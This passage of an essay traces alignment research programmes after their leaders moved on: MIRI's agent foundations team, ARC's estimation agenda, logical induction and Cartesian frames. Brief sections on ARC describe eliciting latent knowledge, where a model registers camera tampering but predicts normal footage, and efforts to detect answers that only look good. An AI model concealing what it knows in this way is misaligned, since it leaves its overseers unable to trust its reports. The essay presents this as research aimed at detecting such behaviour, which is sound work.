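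Duleba nevertheless discovered that he had a lot in his head that he had never properly written down or explained. She plans to write it up, which would make the programme easier to preserve. She mostly regards this as preparation for the real work, though she thinks writing may expose a missing or faulty piece and so lead to something new.

Duleba's account supports Naur and Thurston, because she wants to continue someone else's programme and depends on its architect for knowledge that his publications don't contain. Her account doesn't refute Soares, whose argument was about people who arrive with a vision of their own. The arrangement takes little of Wentworth's time, since three hours is less than a tenth of a working week, but it requires him to stay available and Duleba to have an income. She left MIRI near the beginning of 2026 and was still waiting to hear about a grant when she described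 the work.

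## How a programme loses its architect

An architect may turn to a new subject, leave the institution or the whole field, or run out of funding. These cases differ in how much help a successor can still get. An architect who has only changed subject can still answer questions. Freedman had moved on long before 2013, but he could still lecture on his proof when Teichner asked him to. An architect who has left is harder to reach, because their new employer's work comes first and former colleagues no longer see them every day. When the funding ends, the architect may be willing to continue but has to find other work, as does everyone else it paid.

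In the imaginary programme from earlier, only Ines can change the definitions. If she turns to another subject, Omar can phone her when a definition looks wrong. If she joins a government agency, he may get an hour with her every few months. If their employer stops paying all four members, the programme can lose in one day everyone who checks, teaches or extends it.

One loss can also cause another. At MIRI, the leaders who sponsored agent foundations lost hope in it, though the researchers did not, and when the leaders changed focus, they stopped paying the researchers' salaries. At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the salaries continued after the architect left.

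### MIRI's leaders lose hope

In 2017 MIRI's leaders began a different programme, to find a new way of building AI systems that people could align, without gradient descent, the process of small repeated corrections that developers use to train modern neural networks. By December 2019 they felt they were making steady progress but were disappointed with the concrete results. A year later Soares wrote, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

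Soares didn't know whether they had carried out the plan badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Part of the trouble was slow progress. He thought alignment researchers were working to a deadline and should switch from a project that was going too slowly to one with a real chance of affecting the first AI systems with general human-level abilities.

Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the 2017 work and some moved to other experiments. MIRI recognised that rescue attempts took time away from looking for a better plan. Outsiders had little chance to attempt a rescue themselves, because MIRI had kept the research private.

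Agent foundations was not part of this failure. In the same update, MIRI named Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism as its most interesting public work of 2020. Nor was MIRI short of money, as it expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year and had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. Over the next two years, MIRI supported agent foundations on a smaller scale. Remote work and changes in membership disrupted the team, but its research never stopped.

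MIRI began to change its strategy in 2023. Malo Bourgon, who became its chief executive that autumn, explained the change in January 2024. MIRI would try to persuade governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and would explain the danger to a broad audience. Research would probably be a lower priority than either. MIRI's leaders thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction unless policy gave them more time. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away, and the mean was 14.6 years.

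A note in the announcement dissented from the decision, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and that its experience in agent foundations could help produce theory useful to regulators. Bourgon himself still planned to continue the alignment research programmes. At the end of that year, MIRI (2024) dated the start of the programmes' decline to late 2020 and 2021, well before the change of strategy.

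### The end of the agent foundations team

Within six months of Bourgon's announcement, MIRI parted with the agent foundations team. MIRI explained that AI capabilities had advanced rapidly and that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results from this kind of work in time. It praised the team's research and said that senior leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives and manages donations for a group without charitable status, and here the team's money would have been reserved for the team's use. MIRI didn't explain why it rejected these options, except to say that parting ways "made the most sense".

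Some readers of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter found this puzzling. One pointed out that the purpose of pausing AI development is to use the extra time, and asked why MIRI wouldn't sponsor research on problems it believed somebody had to solve. A MIRI employee replied that the leaders as a whole didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves. But the employee thought it was good that the research existed, and said MIRI still sponsored some other alignment work.

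Another reader drafted an open letter against the decision but changed their mind after talking to the team. The reader concluded that the researchers would be better off in their own organisation, where they could raise money and set their own agendas, than in one whose leaders had little hope for their work. Creating one proved difficult. The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a funder of work on catastrophic risks, on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. It received only fairly small amounts, and the researchers had to apply separately.

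The team had not agreed on a leader or a common agenda. Some people discussing its future thought this was right, because each researcher could follow whatever looked most promising. The same would follow from Soares's argument about leaders with different intuitions. The lack of agreement may not have helped with fundraising, because a funder who wanted to save "the programme" would have had to choose among several programmes.

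A shortage of cash probably doesn't explain MIRI's decision, since its stated reasons didn't mention cost and it held no fundraiser between 2019 and December 2025. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $3.4 million from the fundraiser and matching money, $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. These gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. They came too late to affect what happened in 2024 and went to an organisation with a different strategy, but a research programme can lose its home even when its institution is thriving.

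The agent foundations team had several capable members but only one employer, which is the risk Villa described. One decision ended all their salaries at once. MIRI kept some of this expertise, however. In May 2026, its staff list still gave "Research" as the role of Sam Eisenstat and Benya Fallenstein, who had both contributed to agent foundations.

### Demski and Garrabrant since 2024

By August 2024, Demski had been out of a job for just over a month and had not found funding. MIRI's decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and he then spent time applying for grants and looking for jobs. People inside and outside MIRI had told him he should carry on with roughly the same research. He decided to do so, and to mostly stop worrying about money for a while.

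He also opened an account on Patreon, a website where people pledge regular payments to someone whose work they like. He didn't expect it to become his main income, though he would have preferred that to regularly justifying his work in grant applications. The highest level he first offered was $50 a month. One reader urged him to add a level of $10,000 a month, equal to 200 pledges of $50, and said it would be enough to pay a full-time alignment researcher.

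Demski describes his main programme as "tiling agents". He studies when an agent that can rewrite itself will preserve certain properties, such as those that make it safe, and more broadly when one intelligence can trust another that it can't predict in detail. He wanted to do this work in public from then on. Secret research at MIRI had left him feeling burned out, and he thought it went more slowly because fewer people could respond to it.

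Demski's programme survived. His *Understanding trust project update* (2026) reports that he had obtained grants and donations for 2025 and 2026. He also had savings or other funds, and was asking for money for 2027 through Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects. In spring 2025 he led four less experienced researchers in a project at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. Two of them, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, became co-authors of his paper *Understanding Trust*, and the group kept meeting weekly after the project ended.

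Demski's programme counts as continued because a further paper, *Communication & Trust*, relaxed one of the assumptions in *Understanding Trust*. *Understanding Trust* treated self-modification as a special class of action that always worked and whose effects the agent knew. In *Communication & Trust*, any action might disrupt the agent's own computation, and the agent assigns a probability to this.

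Demski also published a post every day in November 2025 and began uploading recordings of his project meetings. He found them hard to edit because he disliked listening to himself talk, so he released them with minimal editing by an AI system. MATS's *Abram Demski*, his profile at a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, lists AFFINE as his employer, so the network eventually provided at least some of the institutional home that the team had lacked. The project he offers at MATS uses logical induction to model trust between people and AI.

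Garrabrant's situation is much less clear. MIRI said that he would continue as an independent researcher, but there appears to be no public record of new publications by him in 2025 or 2026, or of any funding announcement. This is weak evidence that he has stopped working, since he had already spent long periods thinking largely by himself, and a researcher who neither publishes nor asks the public for money leaves little public record. But a stranger who wanted to resume one of his programmes couldn't tell from public sources whether he had time to help.

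### The Alignment Research Center without Christiano

Before ARC, Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. In 2024 he moved to the US AI Safety Institute, where his job, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, was to design and run tests of the most advanced AI models. ARC kept its theory researchers on its payroll. In December 2025, MATS's *Jacob Hilton* listed Hilton as ARC's executive director. He has a doctorate in set theory and had worked with Christiano at ARC.

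The programme changed a good deal while Christiano was away. ARC had been known for its work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when its ordinary output leaves that out. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts camera footage to prevent bank robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may correctly predict normal-looking footage even though it has somehow registered the break-in. The visitor who wrote the account found the philosophy convincing but had trouble turning it into experiments on current models.

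By late 2025 ARC had the more concrete goal of predicting a neural network's behaviour better than is possible by testing it on random inputs. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman (2025) uses an example to explain why. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$, and someone testing random inputs would need about $10^{18}$ of them to estimate it. Someone who understood the structure could estimate the three probabilities separately, using about three million inputs, and multiply them.

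ARC calls its central conjecture the matching sampling principle. Let $M(x)$ be a network's output on a random input $x$. Averaging the output over $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs gives an expected squared error of $\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}[M(x)]$. In its simplest form, the principle is that every type of network has an estimator $G$ which, given a short explanation of a particular network's structure, satisfies

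$$\left(G - E[M(x)]\right)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}[M(x)]$$

in about the same running time. With 10,000 random inputs, for example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it never assumes that the inputs it hasn't examined resemble the ones it has.

Neyman points out that in this version the "explanation" could contain the answer, and the estimator could copy it. ARC therefore requires the estimator to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network, because a short explanation can't contain all the answers. This change repairs a definition, which a programme without its architect should find harder than any other job. ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

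Neyman wrote that ARC's conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest he had seen since he first worked there as an intern in 2022. He was on the team and so not a neutral judge, but he could point to particular results. ARC had an algorithm that was competitive with sampling on simple networks with random weights, and had experiments and a proof sketch to support this. It had also made substantial progress on a small network with one trained layer, which is closer to the systems that companies use.

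Older ideas continued under the new goal. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer traces the matching sampling principle to earlier work on heuristic estimation, the study of how to estimate the result of a calculation without carrying it out in full. He counts the no-coincidence principle among the oldest parts of the agenda. Under this principle, when a computation does something that would be extremely unlikely according to a rough calculation, there is a structural reason.

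ARC had put other parts of the agenda aside. It had hoped to detect when a model gives a good-looking answer for the wrong reasons, but Winer wrote that nobody had stated this hope as a precise conjecture. He couldn't begin to explain how it would work and didn't think anyone else at ARC could either. He thought the most neglected part of the agenda was the question of what a model should be aligned to.

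Winer's account also supports Soares's distinction between finding concepts and using them. Once ARC had the principle, it could give different people different types of network to work on. Winer suggests that one academic could extend the results to transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots, while another studies an example from physics. ARC has also started a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks. But Winer says that working with real-world data still requires too much background to hand to outsiders.

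In August 2026 Christiano came back as executive director, after roughly two years in which other people led the programme. Hilton stayed as vice-president of research. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano writes that his main focus for the next six months will be driving the research agenda forward, and that he wants to hire a chief of staff to manage everything else. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and thinks that if it is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

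He still works one day a week at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the AI Safety Institute), and the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board in September 2026.

The researchers around him have changed too. LessWrong's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* describes an early team of Christiano, Mark Xu and Hilton. In September 2026, ARC's website listed five full-time researchers, including Winer but not Xu or Neyman. ARC has therefore trained newcomers who could explain and develop the programme as others left.

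### Salaries, people and plans

The two organisations differed in most of the things that might help a programme survive.

| | MIRI's agent foundations team | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| **Who withdrew** | The leaders who sponsored it | The founder, for about two years |
| **Salaries** | Ended in 2024, after which the researchers sought their own funding | Continued |
| **Trained people** | Several experienced researchers who then applied for money separately | A team that stayed together and took on newcomers |
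| **Written agenda** | Surveys and lists of open problems, but no agreed plan when the team left | A public agenda with a central conjecture and smaller problems to divide up |

Salaries probably mattered most in the short term. Demski spent months on applications, while ARC's researchers could spend that time on mathematics. They could also keep learning from one another, which Naur and Thurston would consider more important than any document. A written agenda seems to have mattered less, because MIRI's researchers had written a great deal about their open problems and the team still didn't stay together. ARC's plan may have been more useful because its researchers agreed on it and could tell when they had made progress. They could test whether an estimator beat random sampling, but no such test can settle whether a definition of agency is right.

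But ARC had all three advantages at once, so comparing it with MIRI can't separate the effects of each. The reasons for the losses also differed. MIRI withdrew its support because its leaders had lost hope in the research, and if they were right, the programme might have struggled even with secure funding. Christiano left ARC without giving up on its agenda, and two years later he was enthusiastic enough to come back.

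His absence wasn't a clean test either. ARC credits him as a collaborator on research it published after Neyman's update, so he may have helped the team before he formally returned. It is also unclear who first proposed the matching sampling principle. ARC's experience is good evidence that a programme can make progress for two years under someone other than its founder, but not that the programme could have done without him for ten.

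Demski's case is different because he, the programme's architect, kept it going after losing his employer. Hsia and Rapoport have helped him write a paper, but nobody yet knows whether they or anyone else would continue the work if he stopped.

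## Logical induction after its authors moved on

Logical induction is a theory of how confident to be in mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues published it in 2016, when all five authors were at MIRI. It is the oldest of Garrabrant's three frameworks, and other people have had ten years to build on it. Its authors have all since turned to something else.

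### Uncertainty about mathematics

The 2016 paper opens with the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians then had much evidence for it but no proof. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved it with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI system. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, describes the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. We should be able to use a theory of logical uncertainty to work out how confident someone ought to have been in the hypothesis the day before the announcement.

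Ordinary probability theory can't do this. It works well for a coin tossed out of sight, because no amount of thinking will show how the coin landed, but a person can learn more about a mathematical fact just by thinking for longer.

The trouble comes from a basic law of probability: if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In standard logic every true statement implies every other true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies the claim about the digit. Anyone who obeys the law must then be as sure that the digit is 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything. More generally, they must be certain of every theorem. Philosophers call this logical omniscience and have worried about it since at least 1950.

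### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in an imaginary stock market, which has four parts.

1. A deductive process publishes a growing list of established statements. On day $n$ it might contain everything that follows from the usual axioms of arithmetic by a proof of at most $n$ characters. It could also be a public database of machine-checked proofs.
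2. The market sets a price between $0 and $1 on every statement each day. A share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.60 stands for a probability of 60%.
3. A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares of each statement to buy or sell at the current prices. It must be efficient, which means that its running time on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.
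4. A "plausible world" is a way of labelling every statement true or false that fits the list so far and the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". It may contain contradictions that nobody has discovered yet.

If the market prices both a statement and its negation at $0.60, a trader can sell one share of each for $1.20. Exactly one of the two is true in any plausible world, so the trader owes $1.00 and keeps $0.20. If the prices stay the same, the trader can do this every day and will be $20 ahead after 100 days. The strategy doesn't depend on which of the two is true or what they mean.

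Other profits involve some risk at first. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 10. After nine days the trader has spent $4.50, and in some plausible worlds its shares are worthless. From day 10 they are worth $1 each in every plausible world. By day 100 the trader has made $50 without ever risking more than $4.50.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit and its possible gains don't. Write $T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})$ for what it buys, sells and pays on day $i$ at the market's prices, and $\mathbb{W}(\cdot)$ for the value of its holdings in a world $\mathbb{W}$. Exploitation means that the set

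$$\left\{\mathbb{W}\left(\sum_{i \le n} T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})\right) : n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ plausible on day } n\right\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The lower bound excludes a gambler who keeps raising the stakes, buying 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000, and who can always point to a larger possible win.

The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues call a market that meets it a logical inductor.

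The criterion adapts an argument that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti made in the 1930s, that people whose beliefs break the laws of probability will accept bets that are certain to lose them money. In the original argument, the bookmaker offering these bets could use any logical fact, so only someone who knew every theorem was safe. The new criterion restricts the bookmaker to strategies that an efficient program can find.

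The logical induction criterion also allows any finite number of mistakes. If the prices stayed at $0.60 for 1,000 days and were correct after that, the trader would make $200 in total. Because that profit is bounded, the market could still be a logical inductor. The criterion therefore guarantees nothing about the prices on any particular day.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can produce such prices. Their algorithm combines all the efficient traders into one, then searches for prices at which the combined trader can make almost no profit.

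A part called TradingFirm goes through a list of all the efficient traders and adds one more each day. Another part, Budgeter, makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down a copy's trades whenever they might lose more than its budget in some plausible world. TradingFirm then adds the copies together, giving the copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ a weight of $2^{-k-b}$. The most that the whole combination can lose, in dollars, is

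$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\sum_{b=1}^{\infty} 2^{-k-b}\, b = 2$$

The third part, MarketMaker, receives the combined strategy before it sets the day's prices. Suppose only two traders trade on some statement. At a price of $p$, one buys $0.7 - p$ shares and the other buys $2(0.4 - p)$, where a negative number means selling. At $0.50 the first buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.2, so the combined trader does nothing. MarketMaker would set the price at $0.50.

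With many statements and more complicated strategies, it isn't obvious that such prices exist. The proof uses Brouwer's fixed point theorem. If the points of a solid cube are moved continuously within it, at least one ends up where it started. Here each statement's price is one dimension of the cube, and the movement raises the price of whatever the combined trader is buying and lowers the price of whatever it is selling. MarketMaker searches for prices close enough to a fixed point that the combined trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, so its total gain never exceeds $1. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also uses a fixed point, for Google's Reflective Universal Inductor.

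If some efficient trader could exploit these prices, one of its copies would have a large enough budget to exploit them too. That copy's gains would have no limit, and all the other copies together could lose at most $2, so the combined trader's gains would have no limit either. This is impossible because the combined trader never makes as much as $1, so no efficient trader can exploit these prices.

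Brouwer's theorem applies only because traders must respond to prices gradually. If a trader could buy the statement "the market prices this statement below $0.50 today" whenever its price was below $0.50 and sell it otherwise, the trader would be buying or selling at every price. A trader that changes smoothly from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of such paradoxical statements approach the threshold, in this case $0.50.

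### What follows from the criterion

*Logical Induction* lists 17 properties that philosophers and computer scientists have wanted from a theory of this kind. Its algorithm satisfies 12 of them. The designers aimed for only two, that a computer could run the algorithm and that no efficient trader could exploit it, and the other ten followed. This is the main evidence that the criterion captures something important about good reasoning. The case for probability theory is similar, since many sensible rules follow from one requirement about bets.

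One theorem is that every price converges, and that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. If a price kept moving between $0.40 and $0.60 forever, a trader could buy at $0.40 and sell at $0.60, making $0.20 each time. The limiting price is $1 for every provable statement, $0 for every refutable one, and strictly between the two for any statement that the axioms can neither prove nor refute.

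A less expected theorem concerns patterns. Let $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ be a sequence of provable statements that an efficient program can write down, however hard they are to prove. Then

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) = 1$$

where $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)$ is the price of the $n$th statement on day $n$. Imagine a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though nobody can prove this in general. Anyone can prove it for a particular input by running the program and waiting, perhaps for centuries. It takes no time at all to write the statement "on input $n$, the output is 0, 1 or 2". After finitely many mistakes, the market will price each new statement in this sequence close to $1 by day $n$, possibly long before the program has finished running.

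Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the relationship between the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced formulas without proofs, and G. H. Hardy, who checked them. After enough formulas had turned out to be right, Hardy had good reason to believe a new one before he could prove it.

Another group of theorems is about a logical inductor's trust in its later probabilities, which it treats as better informed than its present ones. Roughly, on the assumption that it will later give a statement a probability above 95%, a logical inductor already gives that statement a probability of at least 95%. The exact theorem replaces "above 95%" with a gradual threshold, because a sharp one would fail for paradoxical statements about the inductor's own probabilities. These theorems address a simple version of the question behind Demski's later work on trust.

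### What the theory can't do

These theorems describe what happens eventually, and no program can compute a general limit on the wait. Suppose a program could give you deadlines for any statement, with one day after which its price must stay above $0.99 if it is provable, another for $0.999, and so on. The price of an unprovable statement settles below $1, so it would eventually be below the required level after one of these deadlines. You could then find out whether any statement was provable by searching for a proof and checking the deadlines at the same time. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can do this for every statement of arithmetic.

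The algorithm is also extremely slow, because it has to simulate more and more traders and search for suitable prices by brute force. Garrabrant and colleagues said that logical inductors are not for practical use. They compared the theory to Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, which no computer can carry out but is related to practical methods that combine many predictors. They hoped that a simplified market with only fast traders might work well in some narrow area, and left this for others to test.

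A mathematician also can't direct the algorithm's effort towards a chosen topic, such as statements related to Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes). *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version for a conference, adds that the way the algorithm changes its beliefs is not very transparent. It may reach a sensible price without showing a human reader why.

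These limits left a successor plenty to do. "Logical Induction" suggests, for example, studying the trade-off between how fast an inductor runs and how soon its prices settle. This is a clear mathematical question that someone could work on without sharing the authors' views about AI.

### Where the five authors went

None of the five made logical induction their long-term subject.

- Garrabrant went on to Cartesian frames and finite factored sets.
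- Soares became MIRI's president. In 2025 he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing against the development of superhuman AI.
- Andrew Critch moved to UC Berkeley and studied cooperation between AI systems. He later co-founded Encultured AI, a company that turned to health care.
- Jessica Taylor, who had also helped write the reflective oracles paper, left MIRI in 2017 and writes independently about philosophy, mathematics and AI.
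- Tsvi Benson-Tilsen co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes technology for choosing the genes of future children. He sees greater human intelligence as one way to reduce the danger from AI.

Garrabrant told Filan in 2021 that he left because he doubted the theory's notion of time. In its definitions, the days come in an order fixed from the start, the list of established statements grows from one day to the next, and a trader can use today's prices and earlier ones but not tomorrow's.

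This order is harder to justify when agents predict one another. In Newcomb's problem, a very accurate predictor puts a lot of money in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box and leave a second one containing $1,000. The predictor acts before you choose, but its action depends on your choice. Garrabrant described this as two kinds of time, physical and logical, that seem to run in opposite directions. A theory that assumes numbered days can't explain where either kind of time comes from.

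He did keep one idea from logical induction, that each trader can bet against a single kind of mistake without betting on anything else. He likewise tends to work with models he knows are partly wrong. He told Filan that much of his thinking had been tied to logical induction, and that he was partly rewriting how he thought.

Demski, who by Garrabrant's account took logical induction more seriously than anyone, did not co-write the 2016 paper, but it drew on his earlier work. It uses a framework he published in 2012 for assigning probabilities to logical statements, and it relies on a later result by him and Will Sawin to show that no algorithm could satisfy all 17 requirements. He was therefore as well prepared to continue the work as anyone who had not co-written the paper.

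### From beliefs to decisions

The most substantial later development came from Demski and two researchers who had never been on MIRI's team, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), they ask how an agent should make decisions when it can't work out all the relevant mathematics, whereas the 2016 paper deals only with beliefs.

Decisions raise a new difficulty because an agent usually learns the reward only of the option it took, and may never discover that another would have been better. A logical inductor, by contrast, receives every statement that the deductive process establishes, whatever prices it had assigned.

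Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer therefore replace traders with hypotheses. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. If it promises more than the agent expects to get otherwise, the agent has to test it from time to time, and may ignore it only if the rewards in those tests have fallen short of what it promised. They call an agent rational if it treats every efficiently computable hypothesis this way and doesn't overestimate its own rewards in the long run.

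Suppose the agent must repeatedly choose between a certain $0.15 and a ticket that pays $1 if some remote digit of π is a 7. If no efficient method can predict the digits, the tickets pay $0.10 on average, and the agent learns to value them at about $0.10 and take the $0.15. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer also prove a result about which strategies such agents can settle on when they play against one another.

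They take logical induction's central idea, testing a reasoner against every efficient rival, and apply it where the original theory had little to offer. But their theorems are about a new kind of agent and make no progress on the old questions about logical inductors, such as the trade-off between speed and accuracy.

### Other answers to the same problem

The Alignment Research Center takes a different approach to a related problem. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu look for a procedure that estimates a mathematical quantity from arguments that fall short of proof. The procedure would start by treating quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. For example, if two long calculations each seem to have a 1/2 chance of giving an even number, the initial estimate of the chance that both will is 1/4. If someone then notices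 that the second answer is always the first plus two, the estimate rises to 1/2.

A logical inductor would also reach good prices for such statements, but by giving more weight to traders that had made money in the past. Christiano and his colleagues want an estimate that changes because of a particular argument, which a person could then examine. This matters because ARC wants to understand what a neural network will do. Their work addresses the same problem as logical induction but doesn't develop its theory of markets and traders.

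*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* is closer to logical induction. It too uses bets to handle statements that may never be settled, but it replaces shares with a system of options. It engages seriously with the framework but presents this system as an alternative to it.

Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, who co-wrote that paper, also helped design a test for AI systems that make forecasts. Nobody can score a forecast about 2030 until 2030, but researchers can check today whether a system's forecasts are consistent with each other. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues ask a system related questions and calculate how much an opponent could be sure of winning by betting against its answers. If the system gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election, the opponent can make the same kind of profit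 as the trader who sold a statement and its negation. In their tests, systems with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate.

This is probably the most practical relative of logical induction, but it uses only the betting idea, which goes back to Ramsey and de Finetti. The test uses a finite set of forecasts and needs no deductive process or theorem about the limit. It would have been possible without the 2016 paper, so it is weak evidence of that paper's influence.

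### Two papers from 2026

Logical induction still appears in introductions to the field. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), which invites mathematicians with no background in AI to work on safety, explains the theory in a section on cooperation between programs. Suppose two programs can read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. If each cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other will, a theorem in logic shows that both will cooperate. But finding the proof may take a long time. Levine suggests that a program could meanwhile use a logical inductor's price for the statement "my opponent cooperates".

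The suggestion is a natural application, but Levine doesn't develop it. The open problem at the end of the section is how long certain proofs have to be. It builds on Critch's later work, and an answer would help with the original method. A mathematician who accepted the invitation would learn what logical induction is and then work on something else.

A second paper is much closer to logical induction, though it doesn't mention it. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that no program can calculate probabilities for all the statements of arithmetic if every theorem must have probability 1 and the probabilities of two statements that provably exclude each other must add up in the usual way. At best, a program can give successive answers that approach the right number, without any indication of how close they are.

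They regard this as almost useless for finite beings, and end by saying they are "still unsure" how to define computable probabilities that learn logically. They suggest allowing inconsistent worlds, or requiring less than knowledge of every theorem.

Logical induction does both. Its plausible worlds may contain undiscovered contradictions, and its daily prices can be wrong about theorems that nobody has proved yet. A computer can calculate each day's prices, and their limits meet both conditions that Mercier and colleagues impose, so the limits are an example of the best possible result they describe. The theory wouldn't remove their whole objection, since it also provides no way to tell how close today's price is to its limit. But it offers a detailed answer to the question they leave open, and had done so for ten years.

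The omission is more striking because one of the three, Josiah Lopez-Wild, had worked with Garrabrant on the philosophers' version of Cartesian frames. He may have known about logical induction and thought it irrelevant to a paper about fixed probabilities. But a philosopher who learned about the subject from their paper wouldn't discover that logical induction existed.

### Absorbed more than continued

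It is reasonable to say that work on logical induction continued until about 2023. Demski was working on ideas that grew out of it in 2021, and in 2023 he, Oesterheld and Conitzer published their theory of decisions. The later papers described here explain logical induction, offer alternatives to it or use a similar idea about betting, but none of them proves a new theorem about logical inductors.

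The label "absorbed" now fits better, though in a weak sense. Other people have mostly adopted the framework's method of testing beliefs against efficient opponents and made less use of its theorems. The label could change if Demski's MATS project on trust between people and AI produces new results about the theory.

Demski also worked on both the 2023 theory and the trust project, the two efforts that draw most directly on logical induction. Many people can check or explain the 2016 paper, and Oesterheld and Conitzer have shown that outsiders can build on its ideas. But it isn't clear who would keep developing those ideas if Demski stopped, so the bus factor for that work may be close to one.

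## Cartesian frames after their author replaced them

A Cartesian frame divides the world into an agent, which makes choices, and an environment, which determines everything else. Garrabrant presented the theory in twelve online posts between 22 October and 11 November 2020. By May 2021 he had published finite factored sets, which he hoped would serve many of the same purposes on better foundations. He left Cartesian frames in order to redo the theory, whereas he and his coauthors had left logical induction to work on other subjects.

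### Choices, environments and worlds

Older models of agency usually give the agent inputs and outputs. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* starts from the agent's options. Let $W$ be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over $W$ consists of a set $A$ of ways the agent can be, a set $E$ of ways the environment can be, and a function

$$\cdot : A \times E \to W$$

which gives the world $a \cdot e$ that results when the agent is $a$ and the environment is $e$. If the sets are finite, the frame is a table with a row for each $a$ and a column for each $e$.

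Garrabrant's main example is someone who decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |
| **No umbrella** | no umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |

The theory describes what the agent's options make possible, without predicting or recommending a choice of row. A fact such as "it rains" corresponds to the set of worlds in which it is true. The agent can ensure a fact if at least one row contains only worlds from that set, and can prevent it if at least one row contains none of them. It controls the fact if it can do both. Here the agent controls whether it has an umbrella, because the first row ensures that it has one and the second ensures that it doesn't. It doesn't control whether it rains, because each row contains a rainy world and a sunny one.

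In this theory, an agent observes a fact if it can make its choice depend on that fact. More exactly, for any two rows $a_0$ and $a_1$, there must be a row that gives the same result as $a_0$ in every world where the fact holds and the same result as $a_1$ in every world where it doesn't. The table has no row in which the agent carries an umbrella in the rain but not in the sun, so the agent can't observe the rain.

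Now suppose the agent looks out of the window before it decides. It has two more options.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |
| **No umbrella** | no umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |
| **Umbrella only if it rains** | umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |
| **Umbrella only if it's sunny** | no umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |

Every combination of a rainy result and a sunny result now has its own row, so the agent can observe the rain. The definition requires even the silly-looking last row, because without it the agent couldn't copy "no umbrella" in the rain and "umbrella" in the sun. Neither table includes a window or an eye. Garrabrant derives the idea of an input entirely from the list of options.

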